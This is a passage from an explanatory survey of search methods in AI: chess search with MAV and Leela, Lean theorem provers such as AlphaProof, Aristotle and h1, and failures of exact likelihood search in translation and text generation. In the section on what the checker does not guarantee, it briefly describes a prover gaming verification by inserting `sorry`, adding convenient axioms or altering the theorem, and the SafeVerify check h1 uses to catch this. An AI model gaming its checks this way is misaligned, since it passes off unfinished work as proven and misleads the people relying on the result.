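Such errors were rare. On positions from chess puzzles, MAV updated the board correctly 100.0% of the time, to the nearest tenth of a per cent, and chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. On randomly generated boards unlike those in real games, both figures were 99.6%. If errors are independent, a simulator with 99.6% accuracy per move would complete a ten-move line without a mistake 96% of the time. With 95% accuracy per move, it would do so 60% of the time.

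The table shows how many Elo points external search added to the same model in the team's own tournaments.

| Game | Gain with 100 rounds per move | Gain with the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 68 | 340 (2,000 rounds) |
| Chess960 | 99 | 324 (2,000 rounds) |
| Connect Four | 244 | 401 (1,000 rounds) |
| Hex | 171 | 335 (500 rounds) |

The chess and Chess960 figures most clearly show the effect of search. In Connect Four and Hex, the model without search used the most probable value band while the search used averages, so part of the gain may come from better scoring. In Hex, an ordinary game program also supplied the rules, because the model had too little training in tracking the board.

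A gain of 340 points means that MAV with search should score about 88% against MAV without it. On a scale anchored to published engine ratings, search raised MAV from 2,923 to 3,209, while Stockfish at its highest level was rated 3,474. The comparison with Stockfish favours MAV, because MAV's 2,000 rounds took 12 minutes per move on average, while Stockfish had two seconds. Schultz and colleagues also caution that the published ratings come from fast games, which MAV with search could not have played.

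These gains are much smaller than the 2,100 points that search added to AlphaGo Zero's network. One likely reason is that MAV learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which Stockfish produces by searching. MAV therefore has some of the benefit of search even without MCTS, which leaves less for MCTS to add. Strong chess players also draw many games, which keeps rating gaps smaller than in Go.

### Writing the search tree as text

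For internal search, Schultz and colleagues built small search trees from positions that Stockfish had scored, and wrote each tree out as text. The text gives a position with its moves and values, follows the first candidate move to the next position, and continues down that branch before returning to the second candidate. It carries the values back to the root by minimax. They trained MAV further on a mixture of 40% search trees and 60% original training data.

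The prompt sets how many candidate moves the model considers at each position and how many moves it looks ahead. In one example, the model first rates moving the queen to d6 highest. It then writes out the positions after its three best candidates and switches to capturing on g6 with the queen, the only winning move. The whole search takes one call to the model, with no outside program to manage the tree.

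With internal search, MAV played better as its search text grew longer. Schultz and colleagues show this improvement in a graph but leave internal search out of their ratings table, so the gain is harder to compare with that from MCTS. The largest internal search trees had four candidate moves per position and looked two moves ahead, for a total of 21 positions including the first, while external search examined up to 2,000.

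In a sample of 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. This shows that it had learned the procedure, though a tree with the right shape can still contain wrong values. The training examples taught one fixed procedure, whereas reasoning models search more loosely within a chain of thought. The length of text that the model can handle also limits the size of the tree. Schultz and colleagues had to leave out examples with five candidates and a depth of three moves because they were too long.

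### Strong chess without a search

If training on Stockfish's evaluations gives a network some of the benefit of search, a good enough network might need no search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested this idea before MAV, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

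Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these evaluations. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move, without examining the opponent's replies, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives the network a rating of 2,682, based on games against different levels of Stockfish, and Schultz and colleagues give it 2,926. An Elo rating means little outside the group of players that produced it, so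 the most useful comparison is a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran themselves.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no search | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of MCTS | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 rounds of MCTS | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

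The transformer nearly matched AlphaZero with search on the 10,000 puzzles, and memorisation can't explain this because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. But it was rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. Search also raised Leela's rating by 566 points and AlphaZero's by 693, compared with their policies alone. Larger transformers played better, though Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether further scaling would close the gap to Stockfish.

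Some of the transformer's failures occur because its input contains only the current position. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network can't detect a coming repetition without the earlier positions. It also made slow progress in winning positions. Forced checkmates and leads of more than about 13 pawns all fall in the top value band, so the network may choose a mate in five over a mate in three, then switch plans on the next move, and each delay adds another chance to make a mistake.

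Ruoss and colleagues kept their model from wandering in won positions by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked certain to win, so the rating of 2,895 includes a little help from Stockfish's search. Schultz and colleagues did without this help by training MAV to name Stockfish's best move, but MAV was still slow to deliver forced mates when it searched for only 100 rounds.

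### Evidence of lookahead in the weights

A network that plays this well in one pass might recognise patterns that usually go with good moves, or it might work out later moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Leela's policy network computes later moves. The network has 15 layers and learned by imitating the results of searches run by an earlier Leela network. It processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token, so researchers can alter what it computes for a single square.

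Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move is good only because of the rook move that follows. If the network uses the rook move to choose the knight move, its computations for h4 should strongly affect that choice.

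They tested this with activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. They ran the network on the puzzle, then on a slightly altered board, with a piece added, removed or moved so that Leela's preferred move changed while the smaller network's output barely did. They copied the numbers for one square, in one layer, from the second run into the first, and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

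Patching the tenth layer at the square where White's following move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting a probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues then excluded this square, the altered square and the destination of the first move. The most influential of the other 61 squares had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to only 37%.

They also found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often linked the destination of White's following move to the destination of the first. Setting this link to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. They then trained a small model, called a probe, to predict White's following move from the network's internal state. The probe identified the move's destination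 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

The probe shows that information about the later move is present, and the interventions show that the network uses it to choose the first move. This is good evidence of lookahead, but a search also has to compare alternatives. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compared several. They also selected difficult puzzles with one clear best line. Many of these puzzles began with a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in those that did not.

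In episode 38.3 of the podcast *AXRP*, Jenner said the team would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for something much broader. He also described an informal test on a few positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. The network's evaluation stayed high when the team interfered with one of the moves but dropped sharply when they interfered with both. This hints that the network compares alternatives in some way, but the team never turned the test into a full experiment.

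Even if the network compares a few lines, its 15 layers do the same amount of computation on every position. MCTS can run another thousand rounds on a difficult position, which may be why Leela still gains so much from it.

### General-purpose models and the state of the board

General-purpose language models have a harder task, because they may have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves. *ChessQA* (2025) describes a benchmark for this skill and reports failures to recover the exact board after long sequences of moves. Few older models could finish a game. Ruoss and colleagues rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1,755 against programs on Lichess, but left out GPT-4 because in an earlier test it had struggled to complete games without illegal moves.

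*ChessArena* (2025) measured how much a list of the legal moves helps. With the list, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking made illegal moves 0.3% of the time. Without it, the rate was 8.7%, and a further 16.9% of answers were in a format the program could not read. If one illegal move ended the game, a player with an 8.7% illegal-move rate would complete a 40-move game about 3% of the time. A small Qwen model with extra chess training made illegal moves 0.2% of the time with the list and 30.7% without it.

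Without the list, OpenAI's o3 made few illegal moves (1.6%), but 51.1% of its answers were unreadable. A poor result in these tests can therefore come from formatting as well as from losing track of the board. Maia-1100, a small chess network that imitates amateur players, ranked first in the benchmark.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested newer systems in January 2026 and found that some models still had trouble with formatting. Answers were not valid chess notation 0.07% of the time for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, 0.67% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 0.47% for Gemini and 14.4% for Claude Opus. The benchmark counts both these answers and readable moves that break the rules as illegal moves, so each model's illegal-move rate is at least this high.

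An evaluator may score an incorrect board without flagging the error. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), researchers asked models to score a position with a white pawn on g1, a square no white pawn can occupy. DeepSeek Chat called it a certain win for White, and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also scored it. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected it as illegal, and a call to a sixth model failed. Stockfish also scored the position, since engines normally receive positions from software that enforces the rules.

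Illegal moves are a serious problem for tree search because the search visits high-scoring positions more often, even if those positions are impossible. If a model proposed illegal moves 8.7% of the time and nothing checked them, more than a third of all five-move lines would contain at least one. MAV could search without outside rules because training on billions of examples had made its board tracking almost perfect. In chess, a general-purpose model can more easily rely on an ordinary program to list the legal moves and update the board.

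## AlphaProof and other provers: search with an exact checker

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In a proof search, it serves much the same purpose as the rules in a chess program. It computes the exact result of each proof step and rejects any step that breaks the rules of logic. The search still needs a model to propose steps, but it never has to rely on the model to predict their results.

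### A proof as a search problem

The state of an unfinished Lean proof is a set of goals. Each goal consists of a statement to prove and the facts available for proving it. An action is a tactic, a short command that either closes a goal or replaces it with new ones. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

The claim that n + 0 = n for every natural number n takes two tactics:

1. `intro n` picks an arbitrary number n. The goal changes from "for every n, n + 0 = n" to "n + 0 = n".
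2. `rfl` tells Lean to check whether the two sides are equal by definition. Lean defines addition so that adding 0 returns the first number, so this closes the goal.

If the claim is 0 + n = n instead, Lean rejects the second tactic, because its definition of addition depends on the number after the plus sign, which is unknown here. Induction works, but the search then has to prove two goals: 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1 given 0 + n = n.

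A step that Lean accepts can still be a mistake. Suppose the goal is "3 is odd or 4 is odd". One tactic commits to proving the first half and another to proving the second, and Lean accepts either. After the second, the remaining goal is "4 is odd", which is false. The search could use all its remaining compute there, since Lean checks only that each step is valid. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BFS-Prover* that board games have clear losing positions, whereas a failed proof attempt can continue indefinitely. Lean can verify a finished proof exactly, but the search needs another guide to choose among unfinished branches.

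### How AlphaProof searches

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Its proof network reads a Lean state and produces both tactics, as the policy, and a value estimate. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the network's size as 3 billion parameters, while *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives 30 billion. DeepMind first trained the network to imitate human provers, using pairs of states and next tactics from formal libraries such as Mathlib, Lean's shared collection of proved mathematics.

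AlphaProof's search adapts AlphaZero's MCTS, with tactics in place of moves. The main change is for tactics that split a goal into several. One successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, just as one good move is enough to win in chess, but a tactic that produces several new goals succeeds only if the search proves all of them.

When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof passes back the value of the hardest one. *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, shows a reward of −1 in the proof tree. If every tactic receives that reward, a goal's value is roughly minus the number of tactics still needed. Suppose a tactic leaves two goals that need about 3 and 12 more tactics. The search gives the split a value of −12. An average would be −7.5, which would make this tactic look better than one that leaves a single goal needing 10 more. The search also works on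 the hardest goal first, because proving the easy one doesn't help if the hard one fails.

### Training on translated problems and on variants

AlphaZero could generate unlimited practice by playing itself, but a prover needs statements to prove. DeepMind used its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the *Nature* paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. This produced about 80 million formal statements, including many versions of the same problem. The translator succeeded on its first attempt 60% of the time. A wrong translation is often still usable for training, because Lean can check a proof of the formal statement even if that statement doesn't match the original problem.

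AlphaProof searched for proofs of these statements and learned from the ones it found. This is the expert iteration loop of AlphaGo Zero, with Lean in place of the rules of Go. For problems that remained too hard, DeepMind added a second round of training, called test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates variants of the problem, such as easier or closely related versions, and trains on them, which specializes the network to that problem before it tries again.

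At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People translated the problems into Lean, and Google DeepMind reported that some solutions took up to three days. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

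The same DAIR.AI summary reports that test-time training raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points over extensive tree search alone. This large gain suggests that longer search with a fixed network has limits that further training can overcome. But the comparison doesn't measure what MCTS contributes, because both versions use it.

### Aristotle: from a tree to a graph

A year later, a system from the company Harmonic solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, which is gold-medal level. *Aristotle* (2025), by the Harmonic team, describes the system's search in detail. Like AlphaProof, the system uses one model as policy and value function and trains by expert iteration, but it merges states that differ only superficially. If two sequences of tactics reach the same goals with the same available facts, the system stores a single state, and the tree becomes a graph. Search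 results from that state then count for both sequences.

The policy's priors also need adjusting for text because a model can write the same proof step in many ways, whereas a chess move has one name. Suppose the model writes one step in two forms, each with probability 0.2, and a rival step in a single form with probability 0.3. The rival ranks first if each form is scored separately. Aristotle instead samples tactics from the model, groups those with equivalent effects and counts the samples in each group, so the first step gets a prior of about 0.4. It then selects tactics with a variant of the PUCT rule.

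When a tactic leaves several goals, Aristotle picks the one with the lowest plausible value, given the uncertainty in the estimate. The Harmonic team point out that the problem is equivalent to minimax. The prover chooses the best tactic, and the choice of goal corresponds to an opponent's most damaging reply.

For each single goal, such as "4 is odd", Aristotle also lets the search try to prove the negation. If the search proves that 4 is not odd, it can abandon the branch for good. This gives proof search the clear losing positions it otherwise lacks, but only for goals whose negation the search can prove.

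Another part of the system writes an informal proof, breaks it into short lemmas, translates them into Lean and sends them to the search. If the main theorem remains unproved, it keeps the proved lemmas and writes new ones. For the IMO, Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, ran many copies of this process in parallel and repeated the cycle several times. It also retrained the model on its own failed attempts at the problem being solved. Harmonic reports that both the lemmas and the retraining helped, but neither result compares graph search with a simpler search.

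### Provers without MCTS

Xin and colleagues, at ByteDance, set out to test whether proof search needs MCTS or a value function at all. BFS-Prover uses best-first search, the method of OpenAI's early prover GPT-f, and always works next on the state with the highest score. For a state reached through L tactics, the score is

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

where each p is the probability that the policy gave to a tactic on the way. With α = 0, the score is simply the log-probability of the whole path. This penalises long proofs, because every extra tactic lowers the total. A path of two tactics with probability 0.3 each scores −2.4, while a path of six tactics with probability 0.6 each scores −3.1, although the policy was more confident at every step of the longer path. With α = 0.5, the scores become −1.7 and −1.3, and the search continues the longer path first.

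Xin and colleagues put much of their remaining effort into training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 900,000 unproved statements. In each round, they removed the statements that a quick beam search could prove and trained on proofs of harder ones. They also trained the model to prefer tactics from successful proofs over tactics that Lean had rejected in the same state.

The table gives their comparison on the test problems of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in Lean. The budget is the maximum number of tactics a prover could request for each problem.

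| Prover | Search | Value function | Tactic budget | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MCTS | No | 0.2 million | 63.5% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Best-first | Yes | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | Best-first | Yes | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | Best-first | No | 2.5 million | 70.8% |

BFS-Prover reached 72.95% by combining runs with different values of α, using a budget twelve times as large as the MCTS system's. Its advantage does not seem to come only from the larger budget, since Xin and colleagues report that it solved 65.0% with 64 passes, or about 77,000 tactics. The two systems still differ in their models and training data, and DeepSeek's system writes whole proofs, so its budget can only be roughly converted into tactics. The result shows that a prover can do well without MCTS, but not that best-first search is better.

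More search improved BFS-Prover's score steadily but slowly. Increasing the number of passes from 64 to 2,048 raised the score by less than six points, or a little over one point per doubling.

Other systems generate a complete proof at once, instead of building a tree of tactics, and send it to Lean. This is best-of-N with an exact verifier, but the model has to write later tactics without access to the goals that its earlier ones produce. DeepSeek moved toward this approach between DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which combined whole proofs with MCTS, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which learned to break a theorem into subgoals and write out the full proof.

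ByteDance's Seed-Prover also writes a whole proof, then revises it using Lean's error messages until it passes. Both it and Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. The Harmonic team consider Aristotle's step-by-step search the most fundamental difference between the two systems, and note that the lead on other benchmarks had alternated between step-by-step and whole-proof provers for two years. Both systems write informal reasoning, break problems into lemmas, reuse the lemmas they have proved and train on Lean's feedback. These shared features are more likely to explain the gold medals than a search algorithm that only one of them used.

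### Simple loops in 2026

General-purpose language models have since become strong enough to use Lean directly. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gives them a deliberately simple program with no search tree. The model edits a proof file, and Lean returns errors and open goals after every edit. The model can also search Mathlib and test proof fragments. After a limited number of turns, a separate checker tests the file. If the proof fails, another model call summarises what worked and what didn't, and the next round starts from the current file and the summary.

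With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this loop solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO for about $8 each. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench, with one run per problem. On a sample of 100 research conjectures that people had already settled, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 78 and AlphaProof proved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, also proved 50, with an estimated cost limit of less than $0.30 per problem.

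Newer models explain some of this lead, so comparisons that use the same model are more useful. The best one involves AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 DeepMind system that evolves proof outlines, rates them with language models, and fills in the details with parallel provers and AlphaProof. DeepMind also built a basic version, a loop like h1. The table shows results on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with every system using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

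| System | Success rate | Average cost when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |
| Basic version, up to three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

Five problems are a small sample, and Moalla and colleagues left out a sixth, Erdős problem 125, because h1 never solved it. Lean timed out on all sixteen of h1's attempts. The full DeepMind system found a proof, so a more elaborate search can still reach a result that a simple loop misses. On the other five problems, the DeepMind system cost more than h1 without solving any more of them.

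How the program connects the model to Lean makes a bigger difference. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, another simple loop, which rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems and AxProverBase solved 18. Over 40% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import, an error that h1 avoids by loading all of Mathlib in advance. Removing h1's tools for searching the library, inspecting goals and testing fragments cut its score from 69 to 49.

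Developers disclose too little to show how much each part of a prover contributes. AxiomProver, from the company Axiom, also solved all six problems at the 2026 IMO, but its cost is not public. DeepMind has not named the model behind a prover agent that solved 66 of the 100 research conjectures. Success rates per attempt are also hard to compare, because one system's attempt can include 16 revisions of a proof plan, while another's allows 50 rounds of work.

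Wei and colleagues conclude in their survey that tree search is most effective when a program can reliably verify final answers. Formal proof meets this condition better than almost any other use of language models. But reliable verification also helps simpler methods, because they can generate thousands of bad proofs without risk of accepting one by mistake. A low success rate is then acceptable. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), AlphaProof Nexus settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, fewer than 3%, each with a checked proof.

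The evidence so far suggests that provers succeed mainly because of the exact checker, a capable model and a large number of attempts, and that MCTS is one workable way to organise those attempts. MCTS may have mattered more when models were weaker and needed more guidance at each step. It could also have helped the newest general-purpose models indirectly, if their training data included proofs found by tree search, but the developers don't say whether it did.

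No current method handles every kind of proof well. The LeanMarathon paper tested Aristotle on formalising two research papers. In 40 hours on one, Aristotle produced 751 lines with two gaps, both in the deepest parts of the argument. After 24 hours on the other, it had one theorem with no proof. LeanMarathon, a system built for long projects of this kind, completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. An earlier version of LeanMarathon had stalled with 26 gaps, so organising a long proof is a separate problem from finding its individual steps.

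### What the checker does not guarantee

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement as written, but not that the statement expresses what a mathematician meant. Small details can make the two differ. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 is 0 because there are no negative numbers, so the familiar rule (a − b) + b = a is false when a is 2 and b is 3. Contradictory assumptions are also dangerous. If a theorem assumes that x is above 5 and below 3, a prover can derive any conclusion.

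Moalla and colleagues found several such errors when they ran h1 on 236 targets from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems in Lean. h1 settled eight, but it also produced short disproofs of statements that didn't match the intended conjectures. One was meant to state the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago, but the Lean version was false because it was missing a condition. Maintainers have since corrected most of the errors. If a missing condition had made a statement too easy instead of false, the search could have returned a valid proof that looked like a breakthrough.

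A strong prover is likely to find such errors, because a flawed version of a hard problem is often much easier to settle than the real one. This is useful when people examine the results. Aristotle, for example, found four false exercises in the Lean version of a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao and gave a counterexample to each. Wrong statements are tolerable as training exercises, but a competition result depends on correct ones. AlphaProof's translator had a success rate of 60%, so DeepMind had people formalise the IMO problems.

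A Lean file can compile even if it contains `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, or if the prover has added a convenient axiom or altered the theorem. h1 therefore keeps the original statement where the model can't reach it, recompiles the submitted file in isolation and uses SafeVerify to compare the two. This check rejects placeholders and all but three standard axioms. The prompt also includes an instruction not to look for ways to avoid the mathematics.

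Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem is new or worth proving. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 728, starting from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. A person had to search for earlier work to support that claim. Because the proof was in Lean, someone also had to translate it into ordinary mathematics before others could judge how original or difficult it was.

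A prover can return a correct proof that its users don't understand. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports a result that Aristotle formalised from an argument drafted by ChatGPT. After Lean accepted the proof, the mathematicians noticed that a key step in the draft was wrong. They had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to find out how it could be correct, and discovered that Aristotle had replaced the faulty construction with one that worked.

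## Searching for the most probable text: empty translations and endless repetition

A proof search can use Lean to check its results, but no program can check a translation or a story in the same way. The simplest substitute is the probability that the language model assigns to the whole text. The model already computes this score, so it needs no extra training, and beam search has long used it to choose translations. In translation, however, searching for probable text more thoroughly than beam search does made the results far worse.

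### Finding the most probable translation

There are far too many possible translations to score them all. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a way to find the most probable one without doing so in neural machine translation (NMT). A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are all below 1, so it falls as the text grows. Once a program has one complete translation, it can therefore drop any unfinished text that is already less probable than that translation.

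Suppose beam search has found a complete translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a three-word opening already has a probability of 1 in 20,000, no continuation of it can be more probable than that translation, so the program skips them all. Like alpha-beta search, it skips only branches that can't change the result. The program follows one text as far as it can before trying the next. Whenever it finds a more probable complete translation, it uses that translation's probability as the new threshold for skipping. At each point it first tries the token that ends the text, which often raises the threshold early.

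Stahlberg and Byrne ran this exact search on 2,169 English sentences, using a standard transformer that translates into German. The table compares it with greedy decoding and beam search with a width of ten. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. A search error is a sentence for which the method did not find the most probable translation.

| Method | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
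|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. This happened most often with long inputs, including nearly every sentence of more than 40 tokens. Three other translation models also ranked the empty string first, at rates from 25.8% of sentences for the strongest model to 47.7%. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) later extended exact search to find several top-ranked translations, since the top one alone may not represent the model's other high-scoring outputs.

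### How a narrow beam hid the problem

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example that helps explain why nobody saw these empty translations in ordinary use. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, decoding means choosing the most probable output.) A Chinese-English model assigned a probability of about 1 in 2,700 to an empty translation of a headline, and about 1 in 15,000 to a good translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people".

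Beam search first compares texts of one token, so it ranks the empty translation against openings such as "The", "Four" and "In". If ten openings are more probable than the empty translation, which has a probability of 1 in 2,700, a beam of width ten drops the empty translation immediately. The remaining texts become less probable with every token and may all end up less probable than the empty translation, but beam search can't return to a text it has dropped.

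A wider beam is more likely to keep a very short text as a candidate until the search selects it. According to Stahlberg and Byrne, Koehn and Knowles reported in 2017 that wide beams give shorter translations. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes an English-German test in which BLEU peaked at a beam width of ten and then fell because the translations became too short. Even with a beam of 100, Stahlberg and Byrne found search errors in 53.6% of sentences. They concluded that translation systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory.

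Best-of-N has the same weakness if it scores samples by the model's probability. In the Thai example, a set of 20 random samples would contain an empty translation less than 1% of the time. A set of 10,000 would contain one about 97% of the time, and the program would select it because it has the highest score. Small sets are fairly safe because the bad output is rare.

Stahlberg and Byrne also tried to stop exact search from choosing translations that were too short. When they required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source, many of the most probable translations were still less than half as long as the source. Length normalisation, another common remedy, divides a text's log-probability by its length. On the roughly half of the test set where they could run these slower searches, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, just below the 37.0 of an ordinary beam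 search of width ten. Exact search reached 37.9 when they fixed the output at the length of the human translation. A real system wouldn't have that length in advance, but the result suggests that probability is a reasonable way to rank translations of the right length.

### Why the likeliest text is untypical

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely run of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely. But there are about 10²⁸ such runs and only one that is all heads, so about 97% of runs contain between 50 and 70 heads. Tossing the coin is therefore a much better way to get a realistic run than searching for the most probable one.

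Text is similar. Writers usually pick a fairly predictable word and sometimes an unexpected one, and a model trained on their writing assigns most of its probability to texts with a similar mixture. A text with the predictable word in every position can be more probable than any single one of those texts and still be unlike what people write.

Length adds a separate bias toward empty translations. Suppose an empty translation has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tokens of a good translation have an average probability of 0.6. At ten tokens, the good translation has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 1 in 165, which makes it far more probable than the empty one. At 20 tokens, its probability is about 1 in 27,000, and the empty one is more probable. For good translations to stay ahead, the probability of an empty output would have to shrink exponentially with sentence length. Yoshida and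 colleagues measured that probability in their translation model and found only a moderate decline.

Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translations as a model error, a failure to learn that a translation should preserve the meaning of its source. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained model could have the same problem. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. The probability of a good abstract is divided among 2¹⁰⁰ texts and that of a bad output among only ten, so a bad output becomes the most probable text if the fraction of bad examples is above about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the fraction would have to exceed one third.

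The two explanations are compatible. Yoshida and colleagues don't claim that real models have learned their data perfectly. To separate the two causes, we would need to know the true rate of empty outputs in the training data. But their argument implies that better training alone may not make the most probable text good, as long as the data contains any such noise.

Other kinds of noise do less harm to a search for the most probable text than to random sampling. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Only about 1 in 38,000 random samples would be free of errors, but the most probable text would have none, because the correct spelling is more likely for every word. This may partly explain why a modest beam search helps in translation, since it removes unlikely errors but doesn't search widely enough to find an empty output.

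### The repetition trap

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues reported that in open-ended writing, beam search and similar methods produce text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random after removing the least probable ones.

Loops form because a model bases each prediction on the text so far, including its own output. Suppose a phrase has just appeared, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the text is of a repetitive kind, such as a song or a faulty web page. The phrase comes again with probability 0.95 in repetitive text and 0.05 in ordinary prose. The chance of a repetition is about 5% at first, 7% after one repetition, 29% after two, and 84% after three. Each repetition is further evidence that the text is repetitive, so the loop becomes harder to leave.

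When GPT-3 was the best-known language model, participants in an online forum debated what this meant for tree search. One argued that repetition would trap any tree search guided by likelihood, so deeper planning would not reliably improve the text. This participant thought that larger models did not seem to have solved the problem, and found it unclear what likelihood measured if a loop could score so well. The participant added that people would expect the gibberish to stop at some point, and that image-generating models did not seem to get stuck in this way.

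Others replied that the model's prediction is correct once the text has become odd. A reader who has seen a phrase ten times can be sure that it will stop eventually and still expect an eleventh. On this view, the model's error is the first token that makes the text slightly too repetitive. Most odd text is hard to predict, but a loop has one obvious continuation. A larger model should make the first error less often, but it would continue an existing loop just as confidently. The first participant doubted that scale had helped and suspected that sampling methods meant to prevent loops were hiding the problem.

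A commenter, EliasHasle, suggested that MCTS could avoid getting stuck in a loop if it maximised the probability of the whole sequence. After following a branch into a loop once or a few times, the search would choose a different token earlier on. This would work if loops had a low total probability.

But a loop may have a high total probability. Suppose entering one divides the probability of the text by a million, after which every token has a probability of 0.98, while the tokens of a good continuation have an average probability of 0.5. At ten tokens, the good text is over a thousand times more probable. The loop becomes more probable after about 20 tokens, and by 50 it is some 400 million times more probable. A search over whole sequences would then choose the loop despite its improbable start. If the search could also choose the length, it might stop immediately instead, since even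 a loop loses probability with every token.

The exact searches by Yoshida and colleagues, on a translation model and a small story-writing model, provide a partial test. The only defect they found in the most probable outputs was emptiness. When they fixed the output length, at values up to 12 tokens, the most probable outputs were almost always fluent if there was room for a complete sentence. EliasHasle's suggestion therefore looks sound for short texts, and the claim that any search on likelihood will fail because of repetition is too strong. Exact search at a fixed length soon requires too much computation as the length grows, so these experiments can't show whether the most probable long texts are repetitive.

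### Larger models and better objectives

Yoshida and colleagues also searched three versions of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained two of these, Alpaca and Guanaco, further to follow instructions. The table shows how often the most probable output was empty.

| Model | Task | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese-English translation | 57.7% |
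| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | Completing short stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Following instructions | 16% |
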